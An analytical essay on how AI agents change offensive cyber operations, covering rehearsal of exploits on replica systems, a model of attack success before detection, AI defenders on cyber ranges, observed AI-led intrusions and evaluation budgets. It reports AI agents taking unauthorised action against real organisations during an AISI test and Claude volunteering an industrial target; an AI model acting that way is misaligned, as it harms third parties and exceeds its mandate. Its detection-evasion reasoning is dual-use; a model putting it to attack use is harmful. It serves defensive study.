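|---|---|---|
| Brainpan, a public training machine | 3 | 0 |
| Custom Linux program | 3 | 9 |
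| Custom Windows program | 2 | 5 |

Fourteen crashes that could have stopped the service on the target happened on the twin instead. Across the eight scenarios, building twins took 2.9% of the total time, while finding and collecting information about the targets took 77%.

These results show that an agent can build a useful replica of a simple program without human help. They are much weaker evidence about r, because only eight runs used a twin and no comparison group worked without one. The count of 14 also depends on the assumption that an agent without a twin would have run the same unstable candidates against the target.

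The targets were also much easier to copy than most real ones. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes Metasploitable 2, one of the training machines, as intentionally full of vulnerabilities. Each scenario in the study had a single machine and no active defences. Building the twin also required obtaining the program from the target itself, which a well-run system may not allow. Andreucci and Castiglione acknowledge that collecting the files created a lot of network traffic, which modern defences would probably detect.

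Even a twin that runs the right program can respond to every probe as the target does and still differ from it in stored data or in a setting that matters only once the exploit runs. The twin also shared the kernel of the computer it ran on, so it couldn't safely reproduce kernel flaws, including the kind that OpenAI's agents exploited.

### Any victim or a named victim

Private networks are hard to copy, but this may not protect many people, because an attacker can choose targets that are easy to copy. Thousands of organisations use the same standard software, so an attacker can test exploits for all of them on a single replica.

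Android is an example. Google builds one core kernel for phones from many manufacturers, who add their own drivers separately. Shehada and Qian found that fixes for the flaws they had exploited took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones, counting only fixes that arrived during the study. Of the Pixel software images they examined, 64% contained at least one of these flaws that was already public on the day Google released the image. Standard cloud images are similar. Wei and colleagues, in their study of kernel settings, note that someone can often find out whether a flaw affects these images by running a test on them.

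The economics are very different for an attacker who will accept any victim. Suppose an exploit costs $1,692, the average in the Android study, and works on 30% of 1,000 possible victims. It compromises about 300 of them at less than $6 each. An attacker who needs one named person's phone pays the same $1,692 for a 30% chance. (Neither figure includes getting the victims to install the app that carries the exploit.)

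If the 1,000 phones share the same settings, the exploit may work on nearly all of them or on none. The attacker can find out in advance by buying one such phone and testing the exploit on it. When the target is a specific organisation, success may depend on a setting that nobody outside the organisation can see.

The objection is largely right about attackers who don't care whom they hit, and a low average r gives the public little protection from them. It is weaker for an attacker who wants a particular company or power station, but some part of such a target can usually be copied. Its staff may carry ordinary phones, and its website may use standard software. The attacker needs only one of these as a way in, and can rehearse that step on a replica.

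The later stages of an attack are harder to rehearse. SecurityWeek describes an intrusion, analysed by the security firm Dragos, in which an attacker used Claude to explore an internal network. Claude found a management interface for industrial equipment and recommended it as a valuable target, although the attacker hadn't asked it to look for industrial systems. An attacker who knows that a victim uses such a product may be able to obtain a copy, but this attacker learned of it only from inside the victim's network.

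## When attempts on a live system raise alarms

An attacker who can't rehearse a step on a replica has to try it on the victim's own system, where a failed attempt can expose the attack as well as waste computing. Suppose someone uploads a contacts file with a false length to a company's address-book server, hoping to make it print a password, and the server crashes instead. The crash would be useful feedback on a private copy, but at the company it prompts an administrator to look for the cause, and the file is still in the upload folder. The administrator can block the sender and switch off contact imports. If the program's developers also get the file, they can repair the flaw for every customer, and the attacker loses an exploit that might have worked on many other servers.

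### The chance of getting in before detection

Suppose each attempt works with probability p, and defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d. An attempt succeeds with probability p and ends in a detected failure with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Unnoticed failures only delay the outcome, so an attacker who keeps trying gets in before detection with probability

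p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, the chance of success is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%. On a private copy, enough attempts would make success almost certain. On the live system, more attempts can't raise the chance above 17%, and the operation ends in success or detection after about 17 attempts on average.

Now suppose the attacker has a candidate that already worked on a replica and has a 70% chance of transferring to the real system. With the same 5% detection rate, the attacker gets in about 98% of the time. The model that wrote the candidate may be just as unreliable as before, but most of its failures happened on the replica, where the defender couldn't see them.

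| Chance that an attempt works | 1% of failures detected | 5% detected | 20% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 70% | 99.6% | 98% | 92% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that detection ends the operation. Neither assumption holds exactly.

If an unknown setting on the target makes every retry of a proven exploit fail, the 98% chance of success drops to 70%. Repeated failures can also be easier to detect, because many defences count them. If a system shuts an attacker out after five failed attempts, candidates with a 1% chance of success per attempt get in about 5% of the time, while those with a 70% chance almost always get in.

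Detection rates also differ between networks, which helps the attacker. Suppose half of all networks detect 10% of failed attempts and the other half detect none. The average is still 5%, but an attacker who picks a network at random and keeps trying gets in 55% of the time, because half the networks never raise an alarm. Detection may also interrupt an operation without ending it. An attacker who can start again three times after losing access, with the same 17% chance each time, gets in 52% of the time.

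### Several defences and very many attackers

Most intrusions involve more than one obstacle. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models an attacker who must break a series of defences. The attacker keeps trying each defence until it breaks, and risks detection with every failed attempt. Broken defences stay broken until the defenders detect the attacker and repair them all.

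In Lohn's main example, a network has 15 defences, each takes 20 attempts on average to break, and defenders detect 5% of failed attempts. Lohn calculates that even if 100,000 separate attackers try, the chance that any of them gets through is less than 5%.

This is far too low, because the calculation assumes every attacker fails the average number of times. In practice, the number of failures would vary, and the few attackers who got lucky early would account for most of the break-ins. By the formula above, an attacker has a 51% chance of breaking each defence before detection, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of breaking all 15. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%.

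Lohn's broader conclusion that a modest improvement in defence can make up for a huge increase in the number of attackers still holds after the correction. With 22 defences instead of 15, the chance of any break-in falls to about 4%. Keeping 15 defences and detecting 10% of failures instead of 5% lowers it to about 1%.

Rehearsal weakens this protection considerably. An attacker with a 98% chance of getting past each defence would get through all 15 about 73% of the time, so even a single attacker would be a serious threat. Few attackers could prepare that well, since the later defences are usually inside a network they haven't seen.

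### Experiments with AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested how much a live defender changes the outcome of an attack. A cyber range is an imitation network for practising attack and defence. The team, mostly from the security company Alias Robotics, first had AI agents attack ranges with no defender and reported success rates of 41% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 41% of the hidden flags across eight networks, and the 100% refers to ranges it took over completely.

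They then added AI defenders to four of the networks. Opus 4.6 was the attacker each time, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics. According to the paper's summary, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%.

On two of the networks, the attacker had 60 minutes to capture flags:

| Defence | Small network (6 flags) | Large network (30 flags) |
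|---|---|---|
| None | 6 captured | 20 captured |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

The headline range leaves out the weaker results, including the four flags out of six (67%) and the defender on the wrong machine of the large network, which made no difference. The team reports 20 combinations of network, defender and strategy across all four networks. In ten of them the attacker got nothing, and in five it did at least as well as it had without a defender. The 55% seems to come from a single run in which the attacker took over six machines instead of eleven.

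The zeros in the table are also poor evidence about detection. The agent that controlled every machine locked down the small network within about three minutes in one run, while an unopposed attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag. The defenders blocked network traffic so broadly that every server on the large network became unreachable, which stops an attacker but would also prevent most companies from working. The results do show that an AI agent can close obvious openings cheaply, since the central defender cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session.

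The other two networks came from a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. These networks are more informative because the team recorded when the defender noticed the attack.

| Network | Defender | Time until detection | Attack contained? | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | No | 6 (11 with no defender) |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | No | 11 (11 with no defender) |
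| Military | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | Yes, 16 minutes later | 0 (16 with no defender) |
| Military | alias2-mini | Never | No | 0 (16 with no defender) |

Detection was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good defence. On the enterprise network, alias2-mini detected the attack much sooner than Opus 4.6 but changed none of the passwords that mattered, and after four hours it locked itself out. On the military network, it monitored the wrong part of the system and never detected the attacker, but strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out.

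Only the military run with Opus 4.6 closely matches the formula's assumption that detection ends the operation. The attacker's scanning set off 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes, and the defender blocked the attacker, which spent the remaining six hours trying and failing to get back in.

The defenders had several advantages. They started 30 minutes before the attacker on these two networks, with a full map and administrator passwords for every machine. A company's security team would normally have these too, but it would also have other work to do. The attacker was also noisier than a careful human would be. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had told it to be stealthy, but it scanned and guessed passwords so heavily that they think their results probably overstate how well defenders detect attacks.

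The larger problem is that each defended result on these networks comes from one run, and undefended runs varied a great deal. In one of the two undefended sessions on the enterprise network, the attacker took over only six machines, the same number as in the run with the Opus 4.6 defender. This was partly because some workstations crashed. On the military network, the attacker took over 16 machines without a defender, but that took about 48 hours over five sessions, while the defended runs lasted roughly five and seven hours. The first undefended session is a fairer comparison, since it lasted just over four hours. The attacker took over three machines in that session and none in the defended runs.

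In *Synthetic APTs*, a follow-up with more runs, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), much the same team, ran 20 attacks on an enterprise range and a military range from the same company. AI defenders had a 30-minute head start in every run. All ten attacks on the enterprise range succeeded, taking over between 2 and 12 machines, and all ten on the military range failed or ended in stalemate. Both patterns held whichever defender was used, so the condition of the network before the attack seems to have mattered much more in these tests than the choice of defender.

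The follow-up had no undefended runs for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the defenders helped. It also restates the earlier result as a reduction *by* 0–55%, instead of *to* 0–55%. Neither version fits the earlier tables, which include runs with complete prevention and runs where the defender achieved nothing.

### Ranges without defenders

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack on AISI's simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the test networks have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and they do not penalize a model for actions that would trigger security alerts.

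The evaluation counts the steps each model completed but not the alerts its actions would have raised. A model that gets in on its first attempt can therefore receive the same score as one that succeeds after a thousand noisy failures.

Even a small risk of detection could change these results considerably. If each completed step carried a 5% risk of ending the attack, only about 19% of otherwise successful runs would get through all 32 steps, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. The uniform 5% risk is only an illustration, since some steps would be almost invisible and others very conspicuous. A model might also behave more carefully if alerts counted against it, so subtracting a fixed penalty would not give its performance on a defended network.

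AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the tests can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The institute plans to use ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, also call for tests with active defenders. They point out that testing attackers alone leaves out whatever AI does for the defence. But they expect defended tests to be much more expensive and complex, with results that depend on the defenders' skill. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* illustrates this dependence, since two AI defenders on the same enterprise network produced very different results.

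### What the alarms caught in a real cloud

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI ran AI agents on a staging copy of its own research platform, kept separate for testing changes. The copy had the same working detection systems as the real platform but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that researchers shouldn't be able to read.

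They found several serious flaws. One model used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic from the staging environment.

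An organisation that relied on the basic product would have had a detection rate of zero against these agents, which could have kept trying indefinitely. The advanced system had a rate above zero, but AISI doesn't report what share of the failures it caught or whether its alerts came before an agent reached protected data. The exercise therefore can't give us a value for d in the formula. It also covered one organisation and was designed to find flaws, so nobody was trying to stop the agents.

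Still, the advanced system detected repetition, among other things. An attacker who relies on many live attempts produces this kind of evidence, while one who arrives with a proven exploit may produce very little.

### Whether AI-led attacks are harder to detect

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expects AI agents to be considerably harder to detect than conventional attackers. In a report for the institute, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) give three main reasons.

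Security tools often detect an attack because it resembles an earlier one, or because an intruder's habits stand out from normal activity. AI agents can behave differently each time, so defenders may have fewer patterns to look for. Companies are also giving AI agents legitimate work on their networks, which makes an unfamiliar agent less conspicuous.

Their second reason is that an attack may involve several AI models and cloud services, leaving each company with only a small part of the evidence. The third is that security teams can currently focus on the relatively few sophisticated attacks, which would become much harder if agents launched such attacks on many organisations at once.

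The argument is plausible, but it is mostly a forecast. Mittelsteadt and colleagues "expect" these difficulties, and they acknowledge early research suggesting that agents leave some recognisable traces. They cite Google's 2025 discovery of malware that calls a language model while it runs. This shows that attackers are trying the technology, but not that defenders detect it less often.

The experiments so far provide some evidence on the other side. The attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* set off thousands of alerts despite its instructions, and AISI's advanced monitoring picked up some of what its agents did. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an unplanned case. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. The team found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.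 AISI was running the agents and raised the alarm itself, so the case is little evidence of whether their targets would have noticed.

This evidence has weaknesses. Opus 4.6 is several releases old, and its noisiness may not be typical of newer models. People also hear mainly about attacks that somebody noticed. None of these sources compares how often the same defenders detect human-led and AI-led attacks on the same network, which would settle whether AI-led attacks are easier to detect.

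The IAPS argument seems weak for attacks that rely on many live attempts, because failed attempts accumulate in the logs however varied they are. It is stronger when an agent has already worked through its failures on a replica and needs only one or two actions on the real system. Better testing beforehand could therefore make AI-led attacks harder to detect even if the agents never learn to be discreet.

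### Alarms that nobody answers

In the formula, d is the chance that a failure leads somebody to stop the attack, which may be much lower than the chance that the failure appears in a log. If a system logs 5% of failures but staff act on only one in ten of those entries, d is 0.5%. An attacker with p = 1% then gets in 67% of the time, compared with 17% if staff acted on every entry.

Slow responses have a similar effect. In the enterprise run with Opus 4.6 as the defender, the alarm came after about two hours, and the defender blocked the address behind thousands of password guesses. It also changed all the passwords on the company's main user directory but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found a new administrator password in the records, and took control of the directory about four and a half hours into the exercise. Mayoral-Vilches and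 colleagues compare this to oversights by human security teams.

Lohn's model assumes that after detecting an attacker, defenders find and repair everything the attacker has broken. If they miss something, the next attacker starts with an advantage. Sperisen and colleagues saw a version of this in their tests, when one AI model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money.

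Even a good response may not deter an attacker who has many possible victims. Suppose 1,000 companies each detect 5% of failures, and the attacker uses untested candidates with p = 1%. The attacker breaks into about 170 companies and sets off alarms at the other 830. Each company will probably keep the attacker out, but 170 break-ins may still be a good result for the attacker, particularly if arrest is unlikely and the attempts cost little.

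Companies can improve their odds by sharing what they detect, since one alarm may then expose the flaw to all of them. Suppose the attacker tries one company after another with the same exploit, and the first detected failure makes the exploit useless everywhere. The average number of break-ins before that happens is

p / ((1 − p)d)

With d = 5%, an untested candidate with p = 1% yields an average of 0.2 break-ins before the first alarm, so the attacker will usually lose it before breaking in anywhere. A proven exploit with p = 70% yields about 47. These figures assume that successful break-ins go unnoticed and that every company installs the repair at once. Defenders may notice a successful break-in too, which would end the run sooner. But repairs can take months to arrive, as they did for the Android phones, and the attacker can keep attacking companies that are still waiting.

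## What observed attacks show

Most of the public evidence on whether attackers use AI to write, test and retry exploits comes from Google. It investigates break-ins through its incident-response firm, Mandiant, and sees some of what attackers ask its Gemini models. In March 2026, Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Google has since reported several cases that suggest this has changed.

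### A script that looked machine-written

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale. It was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login check after a password, on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. To use it, an attacker already needed a valid username and password.

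Google inferred AI's role from the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find and exploit the flaw, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini.

The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked for the code. Google also points out that the flaw was a contradiction in the login rules, which language models are better at noticing than fuzzers are. Anyone with a copy of the tool could have tested the exploit by trying to log in without the second check, but you can't tell from the finished script how many failed versions came before it.

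The criminals may not have tested their exploit well. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in their implementation probably interfered with its use, and that Google thinks its intervention may have stopped the campaign. According to CyberScoop, Google withheld the name of the tool and how it discovered the exploit, so outsiders can't easily check Google's inference.

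### Thousands of prompts

The same report describes APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and validate proof-of-concept exploits. Google's evidence is the prompts themselves, so it did not have to guess at AI use from the style of the code. Google says the group built a collection of exploits that would be impractical to manage without AI.

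This is clear evidence of repetition but less clear evidence of automatic testing, because "validate" could mean running each exploit against a copy of the target or asking the model whether the code looks right. Only running the exploit provides a check that is independent of the model's mistakes.

Google also saw attackers using AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems. It concludes that they were probably trying to make exploits more reliable before using them. This is a conclusion about the attackers' intent and doesn't show how many exploits they finished.

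### From a patch to an attack

In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), but it reported such a case ten weeks later.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's analysts found a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It held a system called exploit_agent, which compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. The server also held stolen data and tools for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. A comment in Russian said that the keys for the language models were for "auto-exploitation". Victim records suggested an interest in French media, entertainment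 and education websites.

Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, called exploit_agent the first example Google had identified of an attacker automating the whole sequence, from finding the flaw to breaking in. Here, finding the flaw meant working out one that the software's maker had already fixed, known as an n-day. The system could use the patch to locate the flaw, so exploit_agent is much weaker evidence that criminals can automate the search for unknown flaws.

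A server containing tools and stolen data is better evidence of an attack than the style of a script. It doesn't show how many break-ins began with an AI-written exploit, because the operator could have guessed passwords for some of them. The press accounts also don't give the number of exploits that failed for each one that worked, or how many failures happened on live websites.

Other attackers do use feedback from live systems. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) lists several open-source attack frameworks, including CAIRN and PentAGI, whose agents choose each action based on the result of the last. Google says these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. This fits the expectation that repeated live attempts attract attention, but it also biases the evidence, because Google is more likely to see noisy attackers.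 It learned of exploit_agent because the operator was careless. Attackers who test privately and send only a finished exploit would be much harder to count.

The clearest case of large-scale use is a campaign in August 2026 against customers of PaperCut, which makes printer management software. Information Age reports that attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations.

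Many people who generate exploits do not seem to test them. Official patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, came out in October 2026. Hundreds of exploits that didn't work then appeared online, and security staff had to check each one. The security firm VulnCheck (2026) had seen the same problem a year earlier, when AI-generated code accounted for much of the growth in public exploits and some of that code was useless or misleading. The number of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of how many working ones attackers have.

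### What the exploitation counts measure

If automatic testing were already producing many more attacks, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited might have risen. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined VulnCheck's list of such flaws together with two collections of flaws whose discovery involved AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws in the first half of 2026.

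The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the general figure counts every flaw newly known to be exploited in those six months, however old, but divides by the number of flaws published in that period. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. Leaving those out lowers the general rate to about 1%, which is a fairer comparison if most of the AI-discovered flaws are recent. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-discovered flaws could plausibly be anywhere between 0.7% and 2.2%, so the data can't rule out a rate twice the general one.

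A larger limitation is that researchers found and reported most of the 1,061 flaws, so the 1.3% measures how often attackers used flaws that AI had found for somebody else. If an attacker uses a model to exploit a flaw that a person discovered, that counts towards the general rate, not the AI rate. A flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret counts towards neither.

Google's September 2026 analysis found that attackers had exploited an even smaller share, 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, more than the 127 it counted in all of 2025.

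The exploited share of disclosures can fall while attacks increase, because disclosures more than doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Some of that growth adds little danger. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* notes that the Linux kernel alone accounted for about 5,000 entries in Google's study period, with no zero-day attacks observed among them. An attacker needs only a few good exploits, so extra entries that nobody would bother to exploit lower the percentage without making anyone safer.

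The totals also depend heavily on who is counting. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found 239 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, almost three times as many as the US government listed, and VulnCheck found about twice as many as Flashpoint. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector* (2026) reported in July that the government's list showed no increase that year.

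| Count | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | First half | 82 | No rise by July |
| Flashpoint | First half | 239 | Not comparable with the others |
| VulnCheck | First half | 495 | Up 10% on the previous six months |
| Google | January to August | 141 | Monthly average up about two-thirds on 2025 |

These lists count exploited flaws, not attacks. A flaw used against hundreds of companies adds one to the total, the same as a flaw used once against one company. AI could therefore cause a large increase in attacks without changing the lists much, particularly if attackers keep using a few reliable exploits.

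### Faster attacks on known flaws

Garrity also found that attackers seem to be exploiting flaws sooner. Among flaws newly known to be exploited, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But roughly 200 were exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

VulnCheck's breakdown suggests the mix within that first month has changed. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 75 flaws between one day and one month after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. This is roughly the pattern to expect if attackers were getting better at turning public information into exploits but not at finding secret flaws.

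Google's figures also support this. The average number of zero-days exploited each month rose from eight in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026, while the average for all exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to 18. By subtraction, the average for n-days rose from about 2.5 to about 7. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, which raised the 2026 average considerably from between nine and ten a month over the first seven months.

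TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) quotes Google as saying only that it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to analyse patches and published exploit code. The exploit_agent case shows that at least one attacker does so, but it can't show how much of the increase comes from AI, and the numbers are small enough that one busy group or a large batch of patches could change them. Google makes this point itself, as ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports.

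Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted by ITPro, suggests that zero-days rose only modestly because either AI isn't yet good enough to find many important unknown flaws, or attackers are finding them and staying hidden. He thinks the second explanation is less likely because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws. The first looks doubtful for AI in general after OpenAI's Linux run, but criminals may not have had access to a model that good by August. They may also have had little reason to search for unknown flaws when so many computers still had known ones.

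### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can run the same tests, and so far they seem to have used them more than attackers have. Google staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one Chrome update in July 2026, according to Business Standard. Garrity expects wider access to advanced models to help defenders more than attackers, because software makers can find the flaws in their products first.

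The argument is strong when applied to confirming a flaw. A software maker has the source code, can build any copy it needs and can start testing before release. But an attacker can use a confirmed flaw immediately, while a defender still has to get a fix written, reviewed and installed.

Suppose a company installs a fix D days after its release, and attackers have a working exploit after E days. If D is greater than E, the company is exposed for

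D − E days

A company that takes 60 days to install a fix is exposed for 30 days if attackers need 30 days to write an exploit. If AI lets attackers write it in one day, the exposure rises to 59 days. The defender may also have confirmed the original flaw in an hour instead of a week, but that doesn't shorten the 60 days. For a company that installs fixes in three days, the same change in attackers' speed raises the exposure from zero to two days.

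Delays can be much longer than 60 days, as they were for the Android phones. But Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future told Bloomberg that the average time attackers took to exploit a vulnerability had fallen from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. His figures must cover something different from VulnCheck's 80-day median, perhaps a narrower group of flaws. The fastest attackers matter more than the median to a company deciding how quickly to patch, and US government guidance now recommends installing some fixes within three days.

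A defender's discovery can help attackers. An AI research agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of its public disclosure and five more within seven. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google treats such cases as an early indicator, not an established trend. Still, every flaw that defenders find and fix gives a system like exploit_agent another patch to analyze.

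How much defenders gain therefore depends on who installs the fix. Cloud providers often repair flaws in their own systems without publishing an entry, so customers are protected without acting, and attackers have no patch to compare with the old code. These repairs are missing from the counts, which probably makes AI's benefit to defenders look smaller than it is. Owners of website software and network equipment often have to install updates themselves. A third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins.

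Over a longer period, defenders benefit because a repaired flaw stays repaired. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects software to become harder to exploit once developers routinely test it with AI, but warns of a "critical window of risk" before then. This seems right for maintained software, but better testing doesn't help a router whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

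## How many attempts a capability evaluation should allow

Counts of real attacks come too late to guide a decision about releasing a model, so developers and governments rely on capability evaluations. Evaluators have to choose how many attempts a model gets at each task, how many tokens it can use per attempt, and whether it is told if its answer was right. A misuser with a copy of the target and an automatic test can give the model many attempts, many tokens, and feedback on every answer. If the evaluator allows much less, the result will probably understate the risk.

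### Larger token budgets

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published a test of how much the token limit matters. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at its private hacking tasks, while Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

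Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but required 25 times as many extra tokens.

Each run was still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. AISI says its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to give precise success rates.

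AISI later expressed the effect as a "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the strongest models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is shaky because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026.

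A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer, even when it counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. On the 32-step simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress over time because, without it, the newest models solve too many of the tasks for anyone to calculate their horizons. This is a sensible reason to keep a low limit when comparing models, but the resulting score shouldn't be used to estimate what an attacker could do. The limit also affects the comparison, since newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

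Extra tokens don't help every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports on a joint testing exercise, describes one model that regularly used up its whole token budget on Cybench but would have gained almost nothing from more tokens. Another model usually gave up long before reaching the limit. An evaluator therefore needs a curve for each model that shows how success changes with the budget.

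One set of long runs can provide the whole curve of success rate against budget. The evaluator checks when each run succeeded and counts it as a failure at any smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends this method because it compares the same model on the same runs. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that an agent expecting to work for a week may plan differently from one expecting to work for a day, so the early part of a long run may not show how well the agent would do on a small budget.

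### From a success rate to a number of attempts

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. In one of its examples, a model solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. In another, a model broke into one machine after another in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success, and many criminals could afford either amount.

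These prices should have error bars. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 60 runs would produce its 1.7% rate. If the figure did come from 60 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 9%, and a success could cost anywhere from $43 to $9,000.

The cost of a success also depends on the token budget at which the evaluator stops each run. With a very small budget, almost no runs succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows and more runs finish. It then rises again because the extra tokens increasingly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or faces a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both measured curves with this shape on difficult tasks. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to avoid both underestimating a model and overspending.

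The token budget with the lowest cost per success is a good estimate of what a cost-conscious attacker would allow for each attempt, but it can understate the most a model can do. Suppose a 10-million-token run costs $2 on average and succeeds on 20% of tasks, while a 50-million-token run costs $8 and succeeds on 28%. The cost per success rises from $10 to about $29, which favors the smaller budget. But some tasks may be solvable only in long runs, and an attacker who needs one of those would pay the higher price.

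Evaluators should base the number of attempts on what the relevant attacker could spend, as Irregular proposes, rather than pick a round number. This works well when the model succeeds at least occasionally, but evaluation is harder when it never does.

Suppose an evaluator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an attacker who makes 100 attempts at a task has less than a 10% chance of success. The evaluator would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.1%, which would take about 2,840 attempts with no successes. At $10 per attempt, the evaluation would cost $28,400, while the attacker's 100 attempts would cost $1,000.

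Few evaluators will do this for every task, so they need other evidence that a model is far from succeeding, which graded tests like ExploitBench's flags can help provide. Evaluators should also report how much they spent before stopping because, as Irregular notes, a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one abandoned after $2.

### What feedback adds

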